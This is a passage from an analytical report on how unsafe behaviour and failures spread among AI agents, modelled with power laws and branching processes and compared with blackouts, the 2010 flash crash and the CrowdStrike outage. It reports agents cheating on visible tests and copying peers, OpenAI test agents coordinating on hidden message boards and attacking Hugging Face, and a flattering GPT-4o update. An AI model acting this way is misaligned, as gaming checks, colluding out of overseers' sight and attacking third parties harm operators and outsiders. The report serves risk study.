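Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Newsroom America reports that after one planted violation, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over successive rounds. That is a rise from about 28 agents to 77, less than one and a half doublings, which is too little to show whether growth was exponential. Warnings from other agents slowed the spread.

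Growth also depends on how the agents are connected. If each agent sees only a few fixed neighbours, as on a grid, new cases appear only at the edge of the affected group. The number affected then grows roughly with the square of time. If the spread has a constant chance of being stopped per unit of time, the final number affected follows a stretched exponential distribution instead of a power law. Networks with many long-distance links can sustain exponential growth for longer.

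These experiments also differ in how rare the first unsafe act is. In Vaid's study, 33% of agents cheated in the first round with no example to copy, after learning that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. When that many agents start cheating independently, spread between agents may explain little of a large total. Results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat.

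Seeing several peers break a rule may have a stronger effect than seeing one. *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* (Laurmaa) describes an experiment at the security company Check Point with one AI agent and ten scripted teammates. The agent broke a rule in 44% of runs when no teammate switched to breaking it, and in 98% when eight did. Direct arguments for breaking the rule reduced violations. The team chose a scenario in which the agent was undecided, so the percentages are not typical rates. But if an agent does become more likely to break a rule as more peers break it, unsafe behaviour could at first spread faster than exponentially, and α would fall as an outbreak grew.

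### Participation in the Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case of unsafe behaviour spreading among AI agents, outside experiments designed to study such spread, occurred in July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents on a cybersecurity benchmark when hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the events from the agents' messages and transcripts in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory.

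OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. On the evening of July 8, one of them posted the first message on what became a shared message board. The number of participants rose very quickly and then much more slowly.

| Period | Agents that had joined | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| First 3 hours | 1 to 53 | 31 minutes |
| Next 3 hours | 53 to 76 | 5.8 hours |
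| Remaining time to the end of July 13 | 76 to about 1,200 | About 29 hours |

If the growth of the first three hours had continued for another three, about 2,800 agents would have joined by then, more than twice as many as ever did.

Some of the later growth also came from outside the group. OpenAI launched more batches of agents on July 10 and 11, and many of those agents joined. Existing participants did not cause these launches, so in a Kesten process the new batches would be part of the inflow. Counting them as spread would overstate g.

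Even the first few hours may not have been strictly contagion. Many agents had received tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and some found the message board while looking for a workaround. If they would have found it regardless of how many agents had already joined, the rate of joining depended on how many were searching. But an active board was presumably easier to notice than an empty one, so contagion and independent searching may both have contributed.

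The attack spread among agents that were already in contact. Wijk and colleagues looked separately at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. The share of these agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% on July 11, although some may have participated only briefly. About 700 agents took part in total, so at least 167 came from outside this group.

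Activity fell sharply at about 01:30 on July 12, when a large fraction of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same time. The cause is unknown, but Wijk and colleagues think an external process probably ended the runs, because so many stopped together and no agent had discussed reaching a shared limit. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13, when the attack was already winding down.

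These figures are somewhat uncertain. The investigators had to reconstruct the timestamps, and the transcripts were so long that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. The investigators caught several errors in the agents' analysis and expect that others remain.

### Unlimited growth or saturation

Participation in the attack looks much more like saturation than unlimited growth. It rose from 20% to 90% of 533 agents, or from about 107 to 480, which is just over two doublings. With more than 90% of the agents already involved, participation could not double again.

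The ceiling for the message board is harder to identify. The 1,200 participants were a small minority of the agents that OpenAI launched, so the total number of agents did not set the ceiling. It may have been the number of agents that were active at the time, had an impossible task and were looking for help. Each new batch of agents would then have raised the ceiling, which fits the jumps in participation on July 10 and 11.

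Applying α = μ/g directly to this incident gives a misleading answer because the board's growth rate clearly did not stay constant. The board lasted about three days before the mass exit, so μ can be estimated from this single observation as about 1/72 per hour. With the 5.8-hour doubling time from the second three-hour period, α would be about 0.12, an extremely heavy tail. But at that growth rate, the board would have had more than 200,000 participants by the time of the exit.

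In any case, one event would provide very little information about μ. If stopping times are exponential, the upper end of the 95% interval from a single observation is nearly 150 times the lower end.

Some evidence suggests that the size of an outbreak affects whether it is detected. On July 4, before the main incident, heavy activity by agents caused an outage in an internal OpenAI system, and a security investigation began the next day. OpenAI paused some evaluations and replaced the affected system, which erased the messages agents had left there. It restarted the experiments on July 7, and agents were exchanging messages again by the following day, so the intervention had not removed the conditions for another outbreak. The mass exit on July 12 had no known connection with the size of the attack.

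The model also assumes that harm is proportional to the number of participants. In this incident, a discovery by one agent could help hundreds of others, and many agents duplicated work. Doubling the number of attackers could therefore have less than doubled the damage, or more than doubled it if a larger group was more likely to include an agent that made an important discovery. The number of participants is some evidence of how the behaviour spread, but it provides no definite evidence about the tail of monetary losses.

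For AI agents, the most defensible claim is that small and medium outbreaks follow a power law, with a cutoff set by the number of susceptible agents that share a channel. Whether they follow a power law at all depends on a stopping rate that nobody has measured. The cutoff offers little protection if companies connect more agents or run more copies of the same model, because both increase the size of the largest possible outbreak. An outbreak that crosses from one company's agents to another's would increase it further. Individual agents can also pass failures along chains of dependent tasks, where the branching ratio (the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes) plays the role of the growth rate.

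### Other cases reported since July

Investigators have since found more message boards. In September 2026, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* described about 18,000 posts on a small German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. *OpenAI agents target obscure sites, Anthropic reveals 4th hacking incident* (The Indian Express, 2026) reported that agents linked to OpenAI also used at least ten other websites to exchange messages between May and July.

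It is unclear how many separate outbreaks these cases represent. Collusion.wiki's investigators think the agents on the German wiki were probably a different group from those that attacked Hugging Face, but The Indian Express treats them as the same group. As with Grok's images, the shape of the distribution would depend on whether an analyst counted the websites separately or as one event.

OpenAI told the technology news site ITPro that it had found no other activity of comparable severity or scale, though its review was still under way (*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*). Vaid's experiments, published in November, used controlled programming tasks and are not another real incident.

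Some of the spread also continued after the period Wijk and colleagues studied. A later set of agents rediscovered the Hugging Face group's message board and adopted the method that group had developed for signing messages. An outbreak may therefore be able to restart after every affected agent has been shut down, if new agents can still find the messages.

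## Network cascades: power blackouts and chains of AI agents

The size of a network cascade depends mainly on the branching ratio, λ (the average number of further failures each failure causes), and on how many parts can fail. Electricity grids are the best-studied case, because utilities have recorded both small failures and large blackouts for decades.

### How one overloaded line disconnects others

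Protective equipment disconnects a transmission line when the power flowing through it exceeds a set limit. Customers still draw the same amount of power, so the flow shifts to the remaining lines in proportions that depend on the physics of the circuit.

Suppose three identical lines side by side carry 165 megawatts (MW) in total, or 55 MW each, and each has a limit of 85 MW. If a falling tree takes out one line, the other two carry 82.5 MW each and stay in service. If the total were about 9% higher, at 180 MW, the other two would have to carry 90 MW each, so they would disconnect too and the whole 180 MW would shift to lines elsewhere.

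Overloading is not the only way that failures spread. Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2004), in *A criticality approach to monitoring cascading failure risk and failure propagation*, add that a disconnection causes a brief disturbance that can make nearby protective equipment operate wrongly, and that operators of a heavily loaded grid have fewer ways to respond. (David Newman, the third author, is not the Newman who reviewed power laws.)

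After one power line fails, the next to fail is often far away. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2015) analysed 14 years of outages at one North American utility in *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network*. They found 6,687 cascades, 84% of which stopped after the first group of outages. In the rest, the next outage was beyond the neighbouring lines 60% of the time, and half of the steps between outages covered more than 100 miles of line.

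### The sizes of North American blackouts

*North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) studies the blackouts that utilities had to report between 1984 and 2006. It uses the fitting procedure of Clauset and colleagues, in which a p-value below about 0.1 counts against a power law.

| Measure of size | Blackouts in the tail | α ± standard error | p-value |
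|---|---|---|---|
| Power lost, western grid | 102 | 0.98 ± 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Power lost, eastern grid | 204 | 0.82 ± 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Power lost, all North America | 123 | 1.16 ± 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Customers cut off, all North America | 252 | 0.82 ± 0.05 | 0.59 |

Three of the four fits are acceptable, and all four exponents are close to 1, the threshold for an infinite mean. Other countries seem to have similar tails. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) lists earlier fits for New Zealand, China, Norway and Sweden, which convert to tail exponents of 0.6 to 0.8.

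With tails this heavy, averages are not very informative. Carreras and colleagues estimated that the average western blackout above 100 MW is about 1,500 MW. They simulated many years of blackouts by resampling the record. One-year averages came within 500 MW of that figure only 15% of the time, and ten-year averages did so only slightly more than half the time.

They also compared the expected cost of medium blackouts, from 100 to 1,000 MW, with that of larger ones. Their best estimate is that cost grows as the megawatts lost raised to the power of 1.5. On that estimate, the larger blackouts account for about 12 times as much expected cost as the medium ones, although they are only about a quarter of the total number. Adding one hypothetical blackout of the entire western grid to the record makes the expected cost of large blackouts almost five times as high.

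The heavy tail seems to depend more on how failures spread than on what starts them. Weather triggered about half of the 427 blackouts reported from 1984 to 1998, but when Carreras, Newman and colleagues removed those blackouts in *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series* (2004), they found practically the same distribution.

### Cascades as branching processes

A branching process is the standard model of such a spread. According to Simkin and Roychowdhury's *Re-inventing Willis*, mathematicians discovered it in the mid-19th century and scientists have rediscovered it at least six times since.

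In the version that Dobson, Carreras and Newman use for blackouts, each failure directly causes a random number of further failures. That number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent rare events, with mean λ. One initial failure causes λ failures on average in the next generation, λ² in the one after, and so on. If λ is below 1, the average total is

1 + λ + λ² + ... = 1/(1 - λ).

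The distribution of the total is easiest to see when λ = 1. The count of failures whose consequences have yet to play out starts at 1. Each time a failure plays out, the count drops by one and rises by the number of new failures it causes, and the cascade ends when the count reaches zero. With λ = 1, the count has no tendency to rise or fall, like the money of a gambler who starts a fair game with $1. It has about one chance in M of reaching M before zero, and getting there takes roughly M² steps. The probability that a cascade exceeds s failures is therefore roughly proportional to 1/√s, which is a power law with α = 0.5.

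When λ is below 1, the count drifts downwards, and in a long cascade the drift eventually wins. The probability of exactly s failures is then roughly proportional to

s^(-3/2) · e^(-s/s0), where s0 = 1/(λ - 1 - ln λ).

The first factor is the power law, and s0 is the cutoff.

| λ | Average total | Cutoff s0 | More than 100 failures | More than 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 1 in 70 billion | Negligible |
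| 0.9 | 10 | 190 | 1 in 58 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 20,000 | 1 in 14 | 1 in 60 |

In this model, cascade sizes follow a power law over several powers of ten only if λ is very close to 1. Raising λ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the average cascade ten times as large, but a cascade of more than 1,000 failures becomes about 1,700 times as likely.

If λ is above 1, some cascades grow until nothing is left to fail. At λ = 1.2, about 31% of cascades do this, and the rest die out, usually while still small. The largest events then form a separate group, as they do in outbreaks among a limited number of agents.

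### Where the grid departs from the basic model

None of the exponents for blackout sizes is close to 0.5. The model counts failed components, while the data measure lost power or customers. This difference could explain the gap only if lost power grew roughly with the square root of the number of failures, so that four times as many failures caused twice the loss.

*Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) instead attributes the power law in blackout sizes to the power law in city sizes. Failures can split a grid into islands, and the size of a blackout then depends mainly on the largest city in the affected island. AI losses could similarly have a heavy tail without any cascade, because the same error by an agent costs far more at a large bank than at a small shop.

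Another problem is that λ changes during a cascade. Dobson and Carreras (2010), in *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events*, examined ten years of line outages and estimated λ by dividing the number in each stage by the number in the stage before. The overall average was 0.29. A constant λ of 0.29 would give a cutoff of about 2 failures, yet one cascade lasted 110 stages.

λ rose over successive stages from 0.18 to 0.38, 0.52 and 0.68, then levelled off at about 0.75, which corresponds to a cutoff of about 27. A model with these values closely matched the observed numbers of outages, whose tail exponent was about 1.8. λ rises partly because each outage weakens the grid. It may also rise because the longest cascades tend to have begun on bad days, when λ was high from the start.

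Even in the later stages of these data, λ is some way below 1. The theory of self-organized criticality addresses whether a grid tends to drift towards that value over the years.

### Links that absorb shocks and links that transmit them

In 2002 the sociologist Duncan Watts published a model that shows how λ can depend on the pattern of links. In the model, each part of a network fails once a certain fraction of its neighbours have failed. If that fraction is one fifth, a single failed neighbour is enough to make a part fail only if it has five or fewer neighbours.

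Suppose links connect the parts at random. With an average of one link per part, λ is about 0.98 at the start of a cascade. With three links it rises to 1.9, because a failure can spread along more links. It then falls to 0.9 with six links and 0.1 with ten, because most parts have enough working neighbours to withstand one failure.

In Watts's model, cascade sizes follow the 3/2 law when the network has just enough links for large cascades to occur. Near the upper end of the range of link density that allows large cascades, almost every shock dies out, but a rare one brings down nearly the whole network. A well-connected part is protected by its many links only until several of its neighbours have failed. Large failures in such a network are hard to predict from the small ones.

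*Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) describes a similar contrast in a model where load shifts away from failed parts. Blackouts in the model could fall into two groups, small and very large. Their sizes approximately followed a power law with a cutoff only when the network was small and had few links.

Links that share losses can also either limit failures or spread them. Suppose a firm owes equal amounts to each of its creditors, and each creditor can lose up to $2 million without failing. If the firm defaults on $10 million and has three creditors, they lose about $3.3 million each and all fail. Ten creditors would lose $1 million each and survive. But if the firm defaults on $30 million, ten creditors would lose $3 million each and all fail, while a firm with three creditors would bring down only those three.

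### The flash crash of May 2010

Automated traders can cause a cascade by reacting to one another's orders. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share indices, already down about 4%, fell another 5 to 6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly.

The staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published the official account that September. It begins with a mutual fund company using a computer program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and soon resold them, often to each other. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but together bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading increased the volume, so the program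 sold faster. The futures price began to recover after an automatic safeguard halted trading for five seconds.

CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, disputed the emphasis on one seller. It said that the seller's orders made up less than 9% of the volume during that period, and that more than half of them went through while prices were recovering. The economist Andrei Kirilenko and three colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash but had made it worse. In 2015, US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them, and alleged that his large orders had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty to spoofing, but the economist Eric Aldrich and two colleagues thought it unlikely that his orders had caused the crash.

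These disputes are mostly about the trigger. Whatever began the process, in the branching model's terms each automated sale seems to have led to more than one further sale for a few minutes. A tail exponent cannot be estimated from a single crash, but this one shows that λ can change within minutes and that a very short pause can lower it.

### What λ might be for AI agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists network effects and destabilising dynamics among seven risk factors for groups of AI systems. One of its case studies is about falsehoods and bias spreading as AI systems pass information to one another. Trout and colleagues want insurers and risk modellers to develop catastrophe scenarios, including some in which failures emerge among multiple agents.

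Agents can pass work, money or instructions to one another, and a flaw in any of these can make the recipient fail too, even if it copies no unsafe behaviour. For example, an agent may do its own job correctly but use a wrong figure that another agent gave it.

*A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (2026) gives the branching ratio for coding agents as the average number of further links through which an affected piece of work can pass on a fault, multiplied by the chance that the fault crosses a given link. A fault crosses a link only if the next piece of work is exposed to it and incorporates it, and tests and reviewers then miss it.

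Suppose each affected piece of work has four outgoing links. If a fault has an 80% chance of exposure, a 60% chance of incorporation and a 50% chance of being missed, it crosses a link 24% of the time and λ is 0.96. The Poisson formula gives a cutoff of about 1,200 failures. If tests and reviewers caught three quarters of the faults instead of half, λ would fall to 0.48 and the cutoff to about 5 failures.

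Some experiments suggest that agents rarely stop an error once it starts to spread. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted an error in the instructions of the first agent in each of six agent frameworks and tracked how many agents adopted it. The error reached every agent in five of the six, including some setups with agents in reviewer or quality-assurance roles. But an agent may trust its standing instructions more than an ordinary message, so a chance mistake might not spread as reliably. Small groups also limit what the results show about λ, because the spread stops once every agent has adopted the error.

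The layout of the agents also matters. In a simple chain, each agent passes its work to only one other, so λ cannot be greater than 1. If an error survives each hand-off 90% of the time, it affects ten agents on average in a long chain, the same as in the branching model with λ = 0.9. But the probability that it affects more than 100 agents is 1 in 38,000, compared with 1 in 58 in the branching model. A chain produces an exponential tail, and a power law requires errors that sometimes spread to several agents at once.

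Researchers disagree about how often agents correct errors. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that an agent typically accepts flawed input without the sanity check a human colleague might make. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, assume that agents can amplify, weaken or correct errors. They measured how individual agents responded to errors in six kinds of workflow, using three base models, and used the results to predict the effect on the whole system. The rank correlation between predictions and outcomes was 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression. This shows that the method can identify the more vulnerable systems, but a rank correlation does not give a value for λ.

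The measure in *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) also differs from λ. It tracks whether false content increases or decreases from one agent to the next, so it is closer to a growth factor for an error's severity than to a count of affected agents. Each agent in that setup receives the original prompt as well as the earlier outputs, which gives it a chance to notice errors.

*Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) uses a branching model, but for claims that agents build on, not for failures. Claims that attract early activity tend to attract more, so λ could rise during a cascade of claims as it does in a grid. The number of agents, the amount of text they can process and the depth of their tasks all limit a cascade's size. A false claim would presumably spread the same way and face the same limits.

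### Checks, limits and human approval

If a check catches a fixed share of errors before they pass to the next agent, λ falls by the same share. When λ is near 1, even a weak check greatly lowers the cutoff. For example, if λ is 0.99, catching 10% of errors reduces λ to 0.89 and the cutoff from about 20,000 failures to about 160.

This calculation assumes the check catches every kind of error equally well, but a reviewer that uses the same model as the agent it checks may miss the same errors. Suppose each error would spread to 1.2 further agents on average without review, and the reviewer catches 95% of ordinary errors but none of a rare kind that makes up 1% of the total. The measured λ is then 0.07 at the first step, but it rises to 0.25 at the second and 0.97 at the third, because the ordinary errors die out and the rare kind makes up a growing share of those that remain. About one in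 320 of the original errors keeps spreading until something else stops it.

Human approval could catch errors that AI reviewers miss, but people have limited time. If an employee can examine 50 outputs an hour and an incident produces 500, the rest must wait or go through unread. If they go through, λ rises just when the cascade is large. Human approval is therefore more useful for a few important actions, such as large payments, than for routine messages between agents. Many companies may not have such controls yet. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

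A fixed limit on hand-offs can contain a cascade even if nobody recognises the error. With λ = 1.2, the average cascade affects about 10 agents if work can be handed off at most five times from the original error, and about 225 if the maximum is 20. Spending caps can similarly limit losses when agents handle money, and an automatic pause can act faster than any human reviewer, as in the flash crash. But the limits must apply even when work moves between companies, because the cascade can continue if another company's system resets the count of hand-offs to zero.

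None of these experiments measured λ for agents in commercial use. It is plausibly well below 1 where agents work in short chains, automated tests check the result, and a person approves anything that leaves the workflow. That is less plausible where many agents reuse one another's work without independent checks. The results in *From Spark to Fire* are a reason not to rely on reviewer agents alone.

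Operators could estimate λ before any very large failure occurs. Carreras and colleagues point out that the average rate of propagation has no heavy tail, so a large utility can estimate it from a single year of line outages. If λ is 0.9, about 350 failures are enough for the 95% interval to exclude 1, even if all of them are minor.

For AI agents, this would require logs that show which output caused which later error. Grouping errors by time alone, as in the studies of line outages, could make simultaneous failures caused by a shared supplier look like a cascade. Operators would also need enough data to estimate λ separately for the later stages. Only 9% of the outages in Dobson and Carreras's ten years of data came after the fourth stage.

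## Preferential attachment: the CrowdStrike outage and reliance on a few AI models

If thousands of companies depend on the same supplier, a single fault in its product can harm them all at once, without spreading from one to another. The total loss then depends on how many customers the supplier has. In many markets a few suppliers have most of the customers, partly because having many customers makes it easier to attract more.

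Buyers tend to choose products that other companies have already tried, that their own staff know and that work with their other software. A large supplier can also spread its development costs over more users. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) mentions this advantage for AI models. Preferential attachment is a simple model of how products that already have many users attract more.

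### How proportional growth produces a power law

The economist Herbert Simon extended Yule's model of species to other kinds of growth, and the result is often called the Yule–Simon process. Suppose each new customer founds a new supplier with probability p and otherwise joins an existing one, chosen with probability proportional to its number of customers. When the market has N customers, a supplier with k customers gains the next one with probability (1 - p)·k/N. A supplier that started when the market had n customers therefore grows, on average, to about (N/n)^(1-p) customers.

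It has more than s customers only if it started early enough, when n was below N·s^(-1/(1-p)). New suppliers appear at a steady rate per customer, so the share of suppliers that started before then is

P(size > s) ≈ s^(-1/(1-p)).

This is a power law with α = 1/(1 - p). Newman derives the same exponent more carefully by tracking the number of groups of each size.

If p is 0.1, α is 1.11, just above the threshold for an infinite mean. The average supplier has 10 customers, but just over half have only one. In a market of a million customers, about 50 of the 100,000 suppliers would have more than 1,000 customers each, and together they would serve nearly half the market.

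The exponent α is sensitive to the assumption that a supplier's attraction is strictly proportional to its size. In a more general version that Newman describes, each supplier attracts customers as if it had c extra customers, which helps small suppliers. With p = 0.1 and c = 9, α rises from 1.11 to 2.11. The physicists Krapivsky, Redner and Leyvraz showed in 2000 that the power law disappears if attraction grows as any power of size other than 1. Sizes follow a stretched exponential if the power is below 1, and a single supplier ends up with almost the whole market if it is above 1.

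### From numbers of customers to sizes of losses

Suppose a supplier's failure costs each of its customers the same amount. If all suppliers are equally likely to fail, losses have the same tail exponent as supplier sizes. But if a supplier's chance of failing is proportional to its size, large suppliers account for a larger share of failures. The density of supplier sizes falls as s^(-α-1), and multiplying it by s gives a density of losses that falls as s^(-α), so the tail exponent of losses is α - 1.

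| Chance that a new customer founds a supplier (p) | Average customers per supplier | Loss exponent, equal chance of failure | Loss exponent, chance proportional to size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 1.43 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.01 | 0.01 |

An exponent as low as 0.11 can hold only up to a cutoff, here the total number of customers in the market. With a million customers and p = 0.1, the average failure affects 10 customers if all suppliers are equally likely to fail, but about 85,000 if a supplier's chance of failing is proportional to its size. With ten million customers, the first average would still be 10, but the second would be about 530,000.

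The truth probably lies between these two assumptions. A large supplier releases more updates and runs more products, and attackers gain more by breaking into it, but it can also afford more testing. If the failure rate grows as size to the power β, the exponent for losses is α - β. With p = 0.1 and β = 0.5, the exponent would be 0.61, still low enough for the average loss to depend on the cutoff. No one seems to have measured β for AI suppliers.

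### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that many large organisations run on their computers. The software runs deep enough in the operating system that an error in it can crash the whole computer. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, the company sent Windows computers a small file describing new attack behaviour to look for. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, a rule in the file required 21 inputs but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing input, Windows crashed. CrowdStrike had a program to check such files before release, but a bug in it let the faulty file through.

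CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Many affected machines crashed each time they restarted, before they could download a correction, so staff often had to delete the file by hand on each machine.

Microsoft estimated that the file crashed 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. But CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, banks and hospitals, so the disruption was much greater than that percentage suggests. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) cites a study that detected network disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals (about a third) immediately after the update.

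Parametrix, which monitors cloud services and insures against their failure, estimated the outage's cost to the largest US companies. The risk modeller CyberCube and the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter estimated only what insurers would pay. Delta Air Lines, which cancelled about 7,000 flights, published a figure for its own losses.

| Estimate by | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Parametrix | Direct losses of Fortune 500 companies, except Microsoft | $5.4 billion |
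| Parametrix | Insured part of those losses | $0.54–1.08 billion |
| CyberCube | Losses under standalone cyber policies worldwide | $0.4–1.5 billion |
| Guy Carpenter | Insured losses worldwide | $0.3–1 billion |
| Delta | Its own losses | $0.5 billion |

These figures differ mostly because they cover different losses. None of them covers the worldwide total, which was presumably above Parametrix's $5.4 billion, since that figure leaves out smaller companies, public bodies and almost everyone outside the United States. Someone with only the insurance claims would have recorded a loss of roughly $1 billion.

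Delta's case also shows that the number of affected customers does not determine the loss. Parametrix put the average loss of the affected Fortune 500 airlines at about $143 million, less than a third of Delta's figure. CrowdStrike disputed its responsibility for Delta's losses and partly blamed Delta for the airline's slow recovery.

The outage shows how much damage a popular supplier can cause, but it is weak evidence for the Yule–Simon process. In that model, customers never switch, and the oldest supplier is usually the largest. CrowdStrike started in 2011, decades after some of its main competitors, and won customers from them.

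The number of machines that crashed depended on the release procedure as well as on CrowdStrike's market share. If the company had first sent the file to 1% of the machines and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike has since said it will release such files in stages. Staged release puts a cutoff on losses without making the supplier smaller, provided the fault appears before the next stage.

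### Three dominant suppliers of AI models

Foundation models are large general-purpose models on which companies build many separate products. Trout and colleagues report that three providers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, account for over 80% of deployments. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also provide roughly 60% of the cloud computing, storage and networking that AI agents run on. Both figures come from other publications, and Trout and colleagues describe the first as a share of deployments in one passage and of the market in another, so neither is precise.

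Preferential attachment may have helped these companies grow, but three suppliers are too few to form a power law. It is simpler to treat the failure of one of them as a common shock, a fault that hits many users at once without spreading between them.

Suppose 10,000 insured companies each lose $1 million if their AI supplier has a serious failure, and every supplier has a 2% chance of one each year. If each company has its own supplier, the average loss is $200 million a year, with a standard deviation of $14 million. If three providers instead serve 35%, 25% and 20% of the companies, and the rest still have separate suppliers, the average remains $200 million but the standard deviation rises to about $660 million. In 94% of years, none of the three fails and the loss is around $40 million. In most other years, one of them fails and the loss is roughly $2 billion, $2.5 billion or $3.5 billion,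 depending on which one.

An insurer could learn very little about this risk from a run of good years. There is a 30% chance that none of the three would fail in 20 years. The insurer would then see steady losses of about $40 million, a fifth of the true average, and no fit to those losses would show that a loss of $3.5 billion was possible.

Trout and colleagues write that single points of failure create "textbook conditions for heavy-tailed loss distributions". In the example, though, losses between $100 million and $2 billion practically never occur, whereas a power law would make them much more common than larger ones. Losses also cannot exceed the $10 billion at stake. As with a power law, one event can still wipe out many years of premiums. But an insurer can find the worst case without estimating a tail exponent, by adding up what it would owe each provider's customers if that provider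 failed.

Real failures would be less uniform. A fault might affect only one version of a model or one region, so the possible losses from each provider would span a range, with the largest coming from a fault that affects all its customers. There are also many smaller suppliers of applications and tools, whose sizes could plausibly follow a power law. Trout and colleagues mention a vulnerability that could have exposed sensitive customer data and affected every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform. They add that security researchers found most documented flaws of this kind before anyone exploited them at scale. AI losses might therefore follow a power law in the middle of the range, with a few much larger losses from failures of model and cloud providers.

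### Whether customers of the same model fail together

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats agents on a shared base model as having a failure correlation close to one. Under this cautious assumption, a company that runs many such agents should set aside the sum of their individual worst-case losses, with no reduction for diversification. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* points out that the same error can have different financial consequences for companies with different customers, fine-tuning and in-house calculations, and some might lose nothing.

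The loss could still be large. If a provider's failure harmed only one customer in ten, the $3.5 billion loss in the example would fall to $350 million, almost nine times the loss in an ordinary year.

Companies may also not know that they share a supplier. Two vendors can sell different products based on the same model, so switching between them would not reduce the risk from that model. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) finds evidence of shared components in US mortgage data, but the data do not show whether the companies would fail together. That also depends on how the companies control changes to the components.

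A company may be acting sensibly when it chooses the best available model, but it cannot see how many others have made the same choice. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has identified concentration among AI suppliers as a possible source of systemic risk. The UK created its regime for supervising critical third parties because of similar concerns about cloud providers.

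### Shared errors across different providers

Using several providers gives less protection if their models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared language models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. They counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Set of models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if choosing at random |
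|---|---|---|---|
| 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A model from Google and one from the AI company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

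Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract independent test-takers too. The percentages also cover only cases where both models were wrong, so they do not measure how often models fail together. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and if the link with accuracy persists, the errors of today's models could be more alike.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market to see how such similarities could affect applicants. Each firm ranked the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked them independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Agreement between firms partly reflects real differences between applicants, so not all of these rejections were errors. But if one model misjudged an applicant,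 the other firms would be less likely to assess that applicant fairly than if they judged independently.

Weaknesses shared by several providers would make an insurer's worst case much more likely. If the three providers in the earlier example failed independently, the chance of all three failing in the same year would be 8 in a million. If they shared a flaw with a 1 in 500 chance each year of causing all three to fail, that outcome would be 250 times as likely. Trout and colleagues list several flaws that could affect models from many providers, including vulnerability to attacks on training data and to "universal jailbreaks", which bypass the safeguards of different models. Researchers have so far demonstrated such attacks only as proofs of concept, and none has caused a major loss.

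### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A provider can change how its model behaves for every user without any visible breakdown. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it too flattering and agreeable. Users complained that it praised bad ideas and reinforced delusions, and OpenAI withdrew the update within about a week. The company said at the time that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

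Trout and colleagues write that OpenAI knowingly made the model more flattering. OpenAI itself said that several changes, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had each seemed beneficial but may have caused the flattery when combined. It also said that its tests before release had looked good but had not specifically measured flattery.

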